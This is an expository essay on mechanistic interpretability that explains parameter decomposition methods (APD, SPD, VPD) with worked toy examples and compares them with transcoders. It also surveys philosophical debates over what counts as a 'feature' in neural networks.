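This argument shows that a dictionary can be wrong without anyone noticing, but it doesn't show that latents are usually wrong. Ameisen and colleagues confirmed their graph for the Dallas question by changing activity in the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves credit such methods with significant advances in understanding what networks represent.

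Single neurons and single weights have exactly the right functional form, since they are the network. But Braun and colleagues object that a neuron-by-neuron description would be far too long and its parts would be polysemantic. Weight-sparse training makes individual weights easier to interpret, but only in networks trained this way. For existing networks, Braun and colleagues wanted larger pieces of the weights that need not follow the boundaries of neurons or layers.

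### Dividing up the weights

All of a network's weights can be written as a single vector in parameter space, which has one axis per weight. A parameter component is another vector in this space, so it can include weights from any number of neurons and layers. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. They argue that a single vector in parameter space implements this fact, even if the weights responsible are scattered over several layers. Removing that vector should change the output on text that needs the fact, but not on other text.

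In the most recent version of the approach, a good set of components has four properties:

1. The components add up to the network's weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. Removing any combination of the others, completely or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

Without the demand for simplicity, the whole network could count as one component and nobody would have taken anything apart.

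The later methods build components out of subcomponents. A subcomponent is a piece of one weight matrix that has a single read direction *V* and a single write direction *U*. It takes the reading of the incoming activations along *V* and adds that amount of *U* to the layer's output. Written as a matrix, it is *UV*ᵀ, the grid of products of each entry of *U* with each entry of *V*. Such a matrix is called rank-one, because all its rows are multiples of one list of numbers. The sum of the subcomponents should equal the original matrix:

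W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

The invented layer with curves and fur shows how one division can be better than another. Suppose the next weight matrix has rows (1.2, 1.6) and (0.8, −0.6). It is the sum of two subcomponents, one that reads the curve direction (0.6, 0.8) and writes (2, 0), and one that reads the fur direction (0.8, −0.6) and writes (0, 1). For the picture with activations (3, 4), the curve reading is 5 and the fur reading is 0. The curve subcomponent therefore outputs (10, 0) and the fur subcomponent outputs (0, 0), so the network could do without the fur subcomponent on this picture.

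Dividing the matrix by neurons would instead make each of its two columns a piece. The first neuron would contribute 3 × (1.2, 0.8) = (3.6, 2.4) and the second 4 × (1.6, −0.6) = (6.4, −2.4). These also add up to (10, 0), but the picture requires both pieces. Over many pictures that contain only a curve or only fur, the division by curve and fur uses fewer pieces, so it better satisfies the second property.

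The third property is stricter than it may look. If one component adds 3 to a word's score and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score by 3, so both count as necessary. The property also excludes lookup tables, which have a separate component for each input. Suppose someone splits a network's only weight, which is 2, into a component of 2 for picture A, another of 2 for picture B, and a third of −2 that makes the total correct. On picture A, the first component alone gives the right output, but leaving the component for picture B in place as well raises the weight to 4 and doubles the output.

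### A toy model with known mechanisms

The 2022 toy model of superposition provides a test, since Elhage and colleagues put its features in by hand. In the earlier example, the model stores two features in the opposite directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with the constant *b* at 0. The weight matrix *W* then has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). The mechanism for the first feature should be the first column of *W*, and that for the second feature should be the second column.

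When only the first feature is active, at 0.8, the second reading is −0.8, which the ReLU turns into 0. If we remove the second column from *W*, the reading is 0, and if we keep half of the column, it is −0.4, which the ReLU also turns into 0. The second mechanism is therefore unnecessary on this input, since removing any fraction of it leaves the output unchanged.

This matrix has rank one but contains two mechanisms. Standard matrix factorizations, such as singular value decomposition, would combine them into a single piece. The methods therefore allow more pieces than a matrix has rows or columns.

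Braun and colleagues reported that their method found one component for each feature in this kind of model, with a small error. They had similar success with two toy models of their own, one that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons and one that spreads its computations over several layers.

### From attributions to random masks

Attribution-based parameter decomposition first uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output on a given input. It then adds up the few components with the largest estimates and trains the resulting partial network to match the original network's output. One further loss term pushes the components to add up to the original weights, and another penalises components that have a high rank or span many layers.

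*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three faults in the earlier method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method took too much memory. It recovered the right mechanisms only for a narrow range of settings, including the number of components to keep, which nobody knows in advance for a real network. It also used gradients to estimate the effect of removing a component, and these estimates are often poor.

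The stochastic method replaced whole components with rank-one subcomponents. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, a subcomponent needs 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. It also replaced gradient estimates with actual removals. A small trained network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance *g* on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask *m*:

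m = g + (1 − g) r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1

The mask can take any value from *g* to 1, so it is always 1 when *g* is 1. Training penalises high values of *g* while pushing the masked network to give the original output. As a result, *g* should stay high only where the output depends on the subcomponent, and researchers don't have to choose how many subcomponents to keep.

The stochastic method recovered the mechanisms in all the earlier toy models and in two harder ones on which the first method had failed in practice. But a subcomponent belongs to only one matrix, so researchers have to group subcomponents afterwards to get a mechanism that spans several layers.

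Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied this method to a transformer that has to repeat a pattern. A special token S appears twice in the input, once somewhere in the middle and once at the end, and the network has to output the token M that followed the first S. It has two attention layers with one head each and no MLP layers, so it must solve the task in two steps. In the first layer, M has to attend to the S before it and record that it follows S. In the second, the final S has to attend to M and copy its identity.

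The decomposition matched this circuit closely. An attention head has three matrices that read from the stream, for queries (what a token looks for), keys (what other tokens are matched against) and values (what gets copied). Five of the six matrices needed only one subcomponent each, and these were mostly important at the expected positions. For example, the first layer's query subcomponent was important at M and almost nowhere else. The second layer's value matrix had 11 subcomponents, about five of them important at a time. Christensen and Smith attribute this to the need to distinguish 128 possible tokens, which one direction could not do reliably. Copying M is arguably one mechanism, so the 11 subcomponents are evidence that a subcomponent is often only part of a mechanism.

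They also reported as a flaw that the decomposed network's first-layer attention pattern was noticeably different from the original's, although its second-layer pattern and its output were almost the same. A decomposition can therefore match the original network's output without matching every step of its computation.

Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. When they took one that was unique to "Woods" and suppressed its direction in the original model, "golf" became much less likely, while the effect on the Bryant sentence was small. For Bryant, they had to suppress one direction on each of his names. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so they had weakened the link from athlete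 to sport but not the reverse link. The effect is clean, but with only two sentences nearly all of the weights are idle. Christensen and Smith warn that training can use these idle weights to add new computations to the decomposition, and they added a loss term to discourage this.

### Masks chosen by an adversary

Random masks test the average case. Suppose 100 supposedly unnecessary subcomponents each shift a word's score by 0.1, half of them up and half down. Under random masks, the shifts largely cancel. But removing only the 50 that push the score down would raise it by 5.

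Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained with random masks alone failed badly in this way, and some masks produced outputs worse than random ones. Their third method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also trains against masks optimised to do as much damage as possible.

They concede that the adversary can be too strict. If a network stores many circuits in superposition, each unused circuit adds a little interference, and an adversary can always select the interference that points in the same direction. In evaluation, they therefore make the adversary use the same masks for a whole batch of texts, so that it can exploit only flaws that recur across them. They do not have a fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

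VPD also fixes a flaw in how simplicity is defined. In some decompositions, a subcomponent seemed to perform two unrelated computations, one when its reading was strongly positive and one when it was strongly negative. Penalising causal importance does not discourage this, because splitting a subcomponent that is necessary on 500 of 1,000 tokens into two that are each necessary on 250 gives the same total. VPD adds a penalty proportional to *s* log₂(1 + *s*), where *s* is roughly the number of tokens on which a subcomponent is necessary. In this example, the added penalty is proportional to 500 × log₂ 501 ≈ 4,484 for the mixed subcomponent and 2 × 250 × log₂ 251 ≈ 3,986 for the two separate ones, so it favours splitting.

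VPD treats whatever the subcomponents of each weight matrix fail to capture as an extra part, so the parts add up exactly to the weights. The adversary may remove this leftover part too, which discourages decompositions that leave important computations in it.

### A four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters that they had trained on the Pile. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million parameters, and left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use after training. On average, 205 were causally important for each token.

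They measured how well different selections of subcomponents predict text. The last column below gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it predicted text as well as each selection does.

| Weights used | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
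| Only those with causal importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each multiplied by its causal importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |

VPD trains its subcomponents to add up to the model's weights, so together they nearly reproduce the model. More importantly, the ones it marks as necessary perform only as well as the model did about a tenth of the way through training. Gao and colleagues' dictionary for GPT-4 had a similar score of about 10%, though it replaced only one layer. The comparison is from Bushnaq and colleagues, who replaced every layer and caution that it assumes the two models made similarly efficient use of their training.

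The decomposed model also had limited robustness to the adversary. The researchers measured how far the adversary could push its predictions from the original model's, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents therefore ruins the predictions, which violates the third property. It is unknown how often a researcher would come across such a combination by accident.

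### Comparison with transcoders

The team also trained transcoders on the same model and compared how much the loss rose when each method replaced all four MLP layers. VPD raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, to imitate each layer's output, did with the same number of active units, and this held for three ways of counting units. But VPD trains on the model's final output, which gives it an advantage when the measure is the loss.

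VPD lost its lead when the transcoders were also trained on the final output. Transcoders trained and tested on the original model's activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. But when the same transcoders received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in all the conditions tested. This is good evidence that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors, and it supports the argument about functional form better than the first comparison does.

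To compare the units' interpretability, the team showed a language model several passages on which a unit is active and one on which it is not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder latents and better than latents trained on the final output. The result depends on ignoring causal importances below 0.1, which improved VPD's scores drastically. The researchers justify the cutoff by noting that raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. On this test of whether each unit has one meaning, units based on weights and units based on activations score about the same.

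The approaches differ most in feature splitting. The researchers ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number active at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of active transcoder latents grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. This is an advance for identifying basic units, because extra capacity did not produce ever narrower units. The likely reason is that splitting a real mechanism into overlapping specialised pieces fails when a mask turns several of them on at once.

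A second test of splitting is less convincing. In a small transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents in the smaller VPD run. But VPD subcomponents generally had low similarity across runs, so the lower figure may partly reflect subcomponents that had no close match, rather than less splitting.

### Attention spread across heads

Each attention layer of this model has six heads. A head scores each token it can attend to by the dot product of a query and a key, and copies more from tokens with higher scores. Researchers have usually treated heads as the units of attention, but a computation can be spread over several heads, and a VPD subcomponent can cover all six.

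VPD divides the score into contributions from pairs of subcomponents, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. Each contribution is the product of the two subcomponents' readings and a number that depends on the pair, the head and the distance between the tokens. If the readings are 2 and 3 and this number is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

In the model's second layer, one query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8%. In several heads, their joint contribution is largest at short distances. Removing the query subcomponent strongly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made no distinguishable difference. Several heads in this model therefore share the computation for attending to the previous token, which researchers usually credit to a single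 "previous token head". The removal is better evidence of this sharing than the fact that subcomponents have weights in every head, which the team regards as only weak evidence.

Another query subcomponent has a high reading on most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems". But it is usually important only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", as in "it is" and "there was", and not "she" or "they". It matters only when a key subcomponent for one of those words is active earlier in the text. This detection is crude, because a verb late in a passage can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. A label based only on the tokens with the highest readings would describe the subcomponent as a detector of linking verbs and miss its dependence on earlier words.

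### The princess and the emoticon

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched in two ways for the subcomponents behind this prediction.

The first search found six subcomponents that, with everything else off, raised the probability of "her" to 0.895. They formed two pathways. One carries information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer, and the other starts at "lost" and favours pronouns that could be its object. Six subcomponents found in the same way for "The prince lost" made the model predict "his", even when the input was the sentence about the princess.

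The second search required the prediction to hold when an adversary chose the masks for everything outside the circuit, and it found 150 subcomponents instead of six. Under this adversary, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005 with the six-subcomponent circuit and was only 0.443 with the 150-subcomponent one, so even the larger set is incomplete.

The small circuit leaves out the subcomponents that suppress competing predictions, even though it looks like a full explanation and predicts "her" better than the model does. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects much circuit research, wherever researchers remove everything outside a circuit in a single fixed way. If so, the small neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues reported would need a similar test.

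One of the six subcomponents is active on female names and text about women, but also in unrelated contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones, so working with weights has not removed polysemantic units altogether.

The most practical promise of the approach is that someone who knows what a piece of the weights does can rewrite it. To test this, the researchers tried to make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face, written as a colon followed by the letter o. They chose one of six subcomponents in the third layer that respond mainly to the first character of an emoticon, kept its read direction, and replaced its write direction with one that raises the score of "o". The edit changed one rank-one piece of one matrix and needed no training, and the model then predicted "o" where they wanted it.

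For comparison, they trained small adjustments to the same matrix with a standard method called LoRA. With 10 examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did but disturbed the rest of the data more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers admit that they picked the task because the model has subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The experiment shows that the label correctly described what the subcomponent does, but not that hand edits are a better way to change a model.

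### Adding up weights and adding up effects

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network's weights are the sum of its mechanisms. The effects of those mechanisms may not add up, because neurons are nonlinear. Suppose one component gives a ReLU neuron an input of 3 and another gives it −2. Separately they produce activations of 3 and 0, but together they produce 1. Understanding what the network computes therefore requires knowing both the components and how they interact.

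Bushnaq and colleagues accept this. Their graphs represent each interaction by one number, calculated for one input, and nobody could compute the output from such a graph without the original model. A preliminary analysis suggested that interactions between subcomponents in the MLP layers are simpler than they might have been.

The approach also assumes that a network uses different parts on different inputs. When several pieces are always used together, the rule about using few pieces doesn't determine how to divide them. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) leaves a vector unchanged. It is the sum of a piece that copies the first coordinate and a piece that copies the second, but also of two pieces that copy the vector's projections onto (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Both divisions use two pieces on almost every input. In such cases the whole matrix is a better candidate for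 a mechanism than its rank-one pieces, so the pieces must be grouped correctly. VPD has a procedure for grouping subcomponents, but the researchers did not tune it carefully and rarely used the groups.

### Cost and labels

The model that VPD has decomposed is tiny by current standards, and decomposing it took a lot of compute. A second transformer predicts the causal importances. Based on the sizes Bushnaq and colleagues report, it has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the decomposed model. Training ran for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 passages. The researchers list scaling as a goal for future work and expect to need better adversaries and importance predictors.

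The predictor determines which subcomponents appear in an explanation, and it is a network that nobody has interpreted. The adversary provides a check on it, but a weak adversary can miss the predictor's mistakes.

Labels still come from examples, as they do for neurons and latents. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a label of about eight words for each of the 10,000 subcomponents that fired most often, based on up to 30 passages where the subcomponent was important and statistics about the tokens involved. The labels for two query subcomponents did not mention that they fire mainly near the start of a text, whatever the text is about. The weights can be used to check a label, because they show what a subcomponent reads and writes, but this is still done by hand, one circuit at a time.

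### Whether there are mechanisms to find

In the toy models, the researchers know the mechanisms and can tell whether a method has found them. The mechanisms of a language model aren't known in advance, but researchers can test a method indirectly, for example by running it again from a different random seed and checking whether it returns the same components.

VPD does badly on this test. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. The average similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with about 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. For whole subcomponents, where both directions must match, it was 0.28. Ordinary transcoders trained separately for each layer reached 0.81. Transcoders trained on the final output, as VPD is, did no better than VPD, so part of the disagreement between runs may come from training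 on the final output and not from working with weights.

The number of subcomponents in use hardly changes with capacity, but different runs do not produce the same ones. The nearly constant count could mean that the network has a definite number of mechanisms, or that there are many equally good ways to divide the weights into about that many pieces.

Bushnaq and colleagues think it quite possible that a language model has a space of decompositions that are equally faithful to how it works, and they consider faithfulness more important than agreement between runs. They describe components with all four properties as strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but add in a footnote that one would first have to accept the philosophical position that non-toy networks have such mechanisms.

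## Whether "feature" names one kind of thing

Researchers have proposed at least six kinds of object as a network's basic unit and called most of them "features". The last column of the table lists what researchers lost by adopting each one.

| Candidate | Definition | Who proposed it | How researchers find one | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One coordinate of a layer's activations, if it has a meaning | Barlow for brains (1972); Olah and colleagues in practice (2020) | Look it up by layer and number, then study what excites it | Properties that a network spreads over several neurons |
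| Direction | A weighted combination of neurons | Olah and colleagues (2020); Park and colleagues (2023) gave a formal version | Compare examples with and without a property, or train a probe | A finite list to inspect, and with it most chances of an unexpected find |
| Property that a larger network would give a neuron | A property of the input that a large enough network would reliably represent with its own neuron | Elhage and colleagues (2022) | Train larger networks and look for the neuron | Anything to point to in the network under study |
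| Latent | One element of a learned sparse dictionary | Sharkey's team (2022); Bricken and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues (2023) | Train a dictionary on a layer's activations | Independence from the dictionary's size, sparsity setting and random seed |
| Subspace | A space of two or more dimensions that does not split into independent parts | Engels and colleagues (2024) | Group latents, or average the activations for each value of a known quantity | One number per feature, and a sharp line between one feature and several |
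| Parameter component | A vector in the space of weights that the network needs on some inputs and can do without on others | Braun and colleagues (2025) | Train a set of components that add up to the weights | A direct link to a property of the input, and so far any application to large models |

The definitions give different feature counts even for a very simple layer. Suppose a layer with two neurons places the seven days of the week at equal steps around a circle, and the next weight matrix adds two days by rotating the circle. The layer has two features if features are neurons, infinitely many if they are directions, and one if they are irreducible subspaces. A dictionary could cover it with seven latents, one pointing at each day, or with ten. Under the 2022 definition, nobody can count the features until someone trains a larger network. The rotation matrix splits into two rank-one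 pieces, but nearly every day needs both, so the whole matrix is the better candidate for a mechanism.

### Different objects under one name

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* treats neurons, directions, latents and circuit nodes alike as parts of the model that a researcher can change. Features under the 2022 definition do not share this trait, because they are properties of the input.

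Researchers in causal representation learning, a neighbouring field, use a different notion of a feature. They assume that hidden factors produced the data, and they ask whether a method can recover those factors. For a set of photographs, the factors might be the positions of the lamp and the camera. A "true feature" in this sense is a fact about how the photographs were produced, and it doesn't depend on any network. Most interpretability researchers don't assume this, so two people can agree that a method finds true features and mean different things.

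*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* distinguishes a content from the vehicle that carries it, which clarifies part of the table. In the layer with the weekdays, Tuesday is a content and the point (0.62, 0.78) is a vehicle. Neurons, directions, latents and subspaces are rival vehicles, while the 2022 definition is mainly about contents. Weights fit neither label well, because they turn one vehicle into another. Contents also differ in kind, since a network might represent an object, a property, or a whole fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The philosopher David Chalmers has pointed out that general talk of features hides these differences.

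Even the standard vocabulary varies. In most work, a polysemantic neuron is one with several unrelated meanings. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* instead applies the terms to features, calling a feature "monosemantic" if one neuron represents it and "polysemantic" if a combination of neurons does. *Unboxing the Black Box* still describes one neuron per feature as the ideal case.

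These are good reasons for authors to say what they mean by "feature", but they do not show that any of the candidates is a bad unit. A network could have natural vehicles even if researchers used the word for six different things.

### Smith's doubts about the strong hypothesis

Lewis Smith's *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) calls a direction in activation space an "atom" and reserves "feature" for what the atom stands for. This distinction separates two claims that researchers often treat as one.

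A large enough catalogue of labelled atoms would describe everything a network does only if two claims were both true. The first is the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that directions represent all concepts. Smith thinks there is now considerable evidence only for the weak form, that they represent some. The second, which he calls the monosemanticity assumption, is that each atom has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation.

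Smith's example of a loop counter shows how the linear claim could hold even if the assumption about meaning failed. Suppose a network repeats one step of a calculation three times and records the number of repetitions along a direction. That direction has a precise function, but the count reaches 3 on every text, so the passages that activate it most have nothing in common. A researcher who judged it by those passages would discard it as meaningless.

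Smith also doubts that the world divides into simple concepts for atoms to stand for. If "dog" is a simple concept, it is unclear whether "greyhound" is one too. If a network stores three colours and three shapes separately, a large dictionary may learn nine coloured shapes instead of the six properties. Smith compares such dictionaries to a number system invented by a character in a Borges story, in which every number has its own name. This is the opposite of a number system, because the names do not show how the numbers relate.

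Labelling a latent can also leave its computation unexplained. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script, but saying that the network uses it to recognise Arabic doesn't explain how the latent works. It might respond only to the characters in a token, or also to grammar, and these would be very different computations.

Smith's most far-reaching argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can know something without storing it explicitly. For example, a chess player with no stored rule for how knights move could still have habits that together produce only legal knight moves, with no single part that stands for the rule. Dennett calls this tacit representation. If it is common in networks, features may sometimes be by-products of a computation, and some computations may produce no features.

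This matters for estimates of how many features remain to be found. Templeton and colleagues found no latent for some London boroughs and took this as a sign that their dictionary was too small. That conclusion follows only if the model has to store each borough as a direction.

Smith's clearest example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. When it prefers one move to another, part of the reason may be a search through many possible continuations, and that reason need not be stored in any internal variable. But much of that search runs outside the neural network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. The example shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but not how much of it language models have.

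A hypothesis this strong can be refuted. Replying to readers of *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith wrote that a mechanism that is hard to express in terms of atoms would be evidence against the hypothesis. He added that a vaguer definition of "feature" could rescue it, and that people often make this move. In a thread that began with the objection *Aren't the MLPs in a transformer straightforward examples of this?*, he cited the weekday circles as evidence against at least the one-dimensional version.

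### What gives a unit its meaning

When a unit is labelled "cats", we can ask what makes it represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* lists several possible answers, including the inputs that activate the unit, the behaviour it produces and its relations to other units. Most labels for neurons and latents are based on the inputs.

Smith thinks the meaning of a unit is its use in the network, and that this use may change from one circuit to another. His example comes from small Pythia models handling sentences with relative clauses, such as "The keys that the man holds are". Several latents seemed to record whether a noun was singular or plural, but the text that activated them most suggested narrower roles for many of them. The narrower labels may not be better, since the latents could be tracking grammatical number whenever the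 model has to choose a verb. If he is right, the question of whether a latent has one meaning is incomplete unless it specifies a circuit.

"Interpretable" also depends on who does the interpreting. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* allows that a network may consistently use concepts people have no words for. It also points out that a label such as "borzoi detector" reflects the researcher's choice of how precisely to describe a unit, and that several descriptions can fit the same causal evidence.

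*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found regions of its brain that predicted social emotions. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. For the Arabic latent, one alternative is that any dictionary would find such a latent because Arabic characters look so different from other tokens. Shuffling the transformer's weights, as Bricken's team did, is a test of that kind.

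Another objection comes from the philosophy of language. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks what language models imply about how words get their meanings. Holism is the view that words get their meanings from their relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view, since they place words with similar meanings close together. Latents suggest a rival view, in which the meaning of "king" is built from parts such as masculine, royal and leader.

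A dictionary rebuilds each activation vector by adding up latents, but Grindrod argues by analogy that this cannot show that latents are units of meaning. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. Many columns will be identical, and a small stock of them could rebuild many words. The columns are parts of the printed words but not of their meanings.

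Grindrod then looks at what latents respond to. In the third sentence of *Moby Dick*, the token "growing" noticeably activates four latents from the dictionary by Bricken and colleagues. One fires on forms of "grow", another on verbs ending in "-ing", and the other two roughly on first-person contexts and on verbs about the body. The "grow" latent carries nearly all of the meaning, so the others do little to break it into simpler parts. A random sample from Google DeepMind's Gemma dictionaries included latents for roofing materials, air conditioning and legal citations, which are no more basic than ordinary words. A dictionary with tens of millions of latents has more entries than the model has tokens, which removes any pressure to find a small stock of shared parts.

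Grindrod concludes that latents have the same status as words. Both would be nodes in one network, with stronger links between more similar nodes. This view is attractive partly because a meaning can stay the same when the coordinates change. Grindrod's earlier work with colleagues treats a word as having the same meaning in two models to the extent that it has the same neighbours in both. The same test could in principle apply to latents from two dictionaries, even if their directions differ.

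But the network needs a countable set of nodes, and there are infinitely many directions between any two. Grindrod replies that nothing meaningful should lie between the latents for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, although they are close together. This is plausible for latents for people but fails for the weekday circle, where Mistral represents very late times on Monday as shifted towards Tuesday. Grindrod allows for some continuous meanings, such as the threshold for counting as "tall".

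The evidence is modest, consisting of one hand-picked sentence and short lists of automatically generated labels. Grindrod claims only that the rival view is not currently plausible. The evidence also concerns word meaning, and the "grow" latent could be a poor building block for meanings but still a good unit for tracing what the model does next.

### The argument from recurrence

Someone who believes that features are real could reply that units shared by separately trained networks are unlikely to be an accident of one training run or of one researcher's preferred labels.

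To test this, researchers run the same text through two networks and look for pairs of units whose activations rise and fall together, regardless of the units' positions in their layers. If one neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 2, 0 and 4, and those of a neuron in the other network are 0, 1, 0 and 2, their correlation is 1, even though the first neuron's activations are twice as large.

In 2024 Gurnee and others used 100 million tokens of text to compare neurons across five GPT-2 language models trained from different random starting points. Only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning they had counterparts that consistently fired on the same inputs. Most of those neurons had clear interpretations, so recurrence does seem to pick out good units, but the great majority of neurons don't meet that standard.

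Latents did better in the 2023 work by Bricken and colleagues, where many had close counterparts in a second transformer. The two transformers shared no weights, but the team trained them on the same kind of text and used the same kind of dictionary on both. The counterparts could therefore reflect the text or the sparsity penalty instead of something both networks had learned. A stronger test would check whether matching latents also have the same effects on the output.

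Recurrence also cannot determine which definition is right, because several candidates can recur at once. Suppose two networks both place the weekdays on a circle. The circle recurs even if it lies in a different plane in each network, but the latents may not recur, because the two dictionaries can divide the circle at different points.

The two networks certainly share a set of relations, namely the order of the days and the distances between them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes a philosophical tradition, structuralism, in which this would be enough. Structuralists such as Henri Poincaré held that theories can change which objects they posit while keeping the same equations, and that science really knows the relations rather than the objects. The paper contrasts this with a "Platonic" view, in which a method should recover the one true set of factors,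 apart from their order and scale. On a structuralist reading, two dictionaries that divide the circle differently need not disagree about anything important.

This reading works as a defense of latents only where researchers know the shape that the latents divide. For most latents that appear in only one run, nobody has identified a circle or curve that would explain the difference between runs.

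### Working without a settled definition

Elhage and colleagues thought research on features could continue without a definition of the term. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, they cited a book by the philosopher Imre Lakatos to illustrate how often research requires people to rethink their definitions.

Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* follows an imaginary class discussing a formula for solids with flat faces. The number of corners, minus edges, plus faces, is supposed to be 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside, the result is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. It is more useful to find the step in the proof that fails for the hollow cube, and restate the formula to cover exactly the solids for which the proof works, than to save the formula by declaring that the hollow cube is not a proper solid.

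The same distinction applies to changes in the definition of a feature. Olah's broader definition of linearity allows features of more than one dimension but still excludes the onion codes in small recurrent networks, so the revised claim can be false. Smith's worry about vaguer definitions applies to revisions that rule out nothing.

The pluralist response is that there is no single correct answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* objects to the assumption of a "One True Decomposition", which it finds in phrases such as "ground truth network features" and in talk of carving networks at their joints. Biologists can treat a neuron's firing as a single event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is the only real one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* similarly describes work on neurons and work on learned features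 as compatible accounts at different scales.

A pluralist would not count splitting as a defect in itself, but would still object to absorption because it leaves a latent with unexplained gaps. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* would judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, causal understanding and intervention, and a latent with such gaps does badly by that standard.

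*Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a feature broadly, as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to", the presence or expression of a concept. The plane that contains the weekdays in Mistral meets both conditions, since the position in the plane indicates the day and moving it changes the model's answer. A direction that a probe can read but the network does not use fails the second condition. The survey adds that a feature may be only one of several representations of its concept. For example, changing a model's activations along a single direction can make it refuse requests or stop refusing, but other structures may also contribute to refusal.

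This definition is easy to apply, and many objects satisfy it. In the layer that stores curves along (0.6, 0.8) and fur along (0.8, −0.6), the direction (0.8, 0.6) is neither the curve direction nor the fur direction. It still predicts curves well, because a picture with a curve of strength 5 and no fur gives a reading of 4.8 along it, while a picture with fur of strength 2 and no curve gives only 0.56. It is also causally relevant, because removing it from the first picture's activation lowers the curve reading from 5 to about 0.4. By the survey's definition it is therefore a feature for curves, although removing it also changes the fur reading from 0 to about −1.3.

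Infinitely many nearby directions would also qualify. Researchers can use the definition to show that a structure is useful for predicting and controlling a concept, and they can rank structures by how well they do both and how little else they disturb. The definition does not supply a list of units, because it starts from a concept that someone has already chosen. It also excludes parameter components, even when researchers can use them to predict and change behaviour, because they are not structures in activation space.

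### Objections to one definition and objections to any

Many of the objections apply to only one candidate. Mixed neurons are a reason to doubt that neurons are the basic units, but they are not a problem for someone who works with latents. Differences between runs count against treating a single dictionary as the list of a network's features, but not against treating latents as samples from a curve. Grindrod's argument counts against latents as parts of word meaning, and the weekday circle counts against the rule that every feature has one dimension.

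Smith's argument about tacit knowledge applies more widely, to neurons, directions, latents and subspaces alike. All of these are patterns in activations, and a network might follow a rule without any such pattern representing it. The argument is weaker against parameter components. If the computation that makes a network move its knights legally is spread over the weights of several layers, a component can in principle capture it in one vector, even if no activation ever represents the rule. Braun and colleagues had something similar in mind for the fact that the sky is blue.

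If a definition of "feature" requires people to understand the unit, then what counts as a feature varies with the interpreter. A network can have separable parts whether or not anyone understands them. Someone could find that removing a certain vector from the weights changes only one kind of output, without knowing how to describe it.

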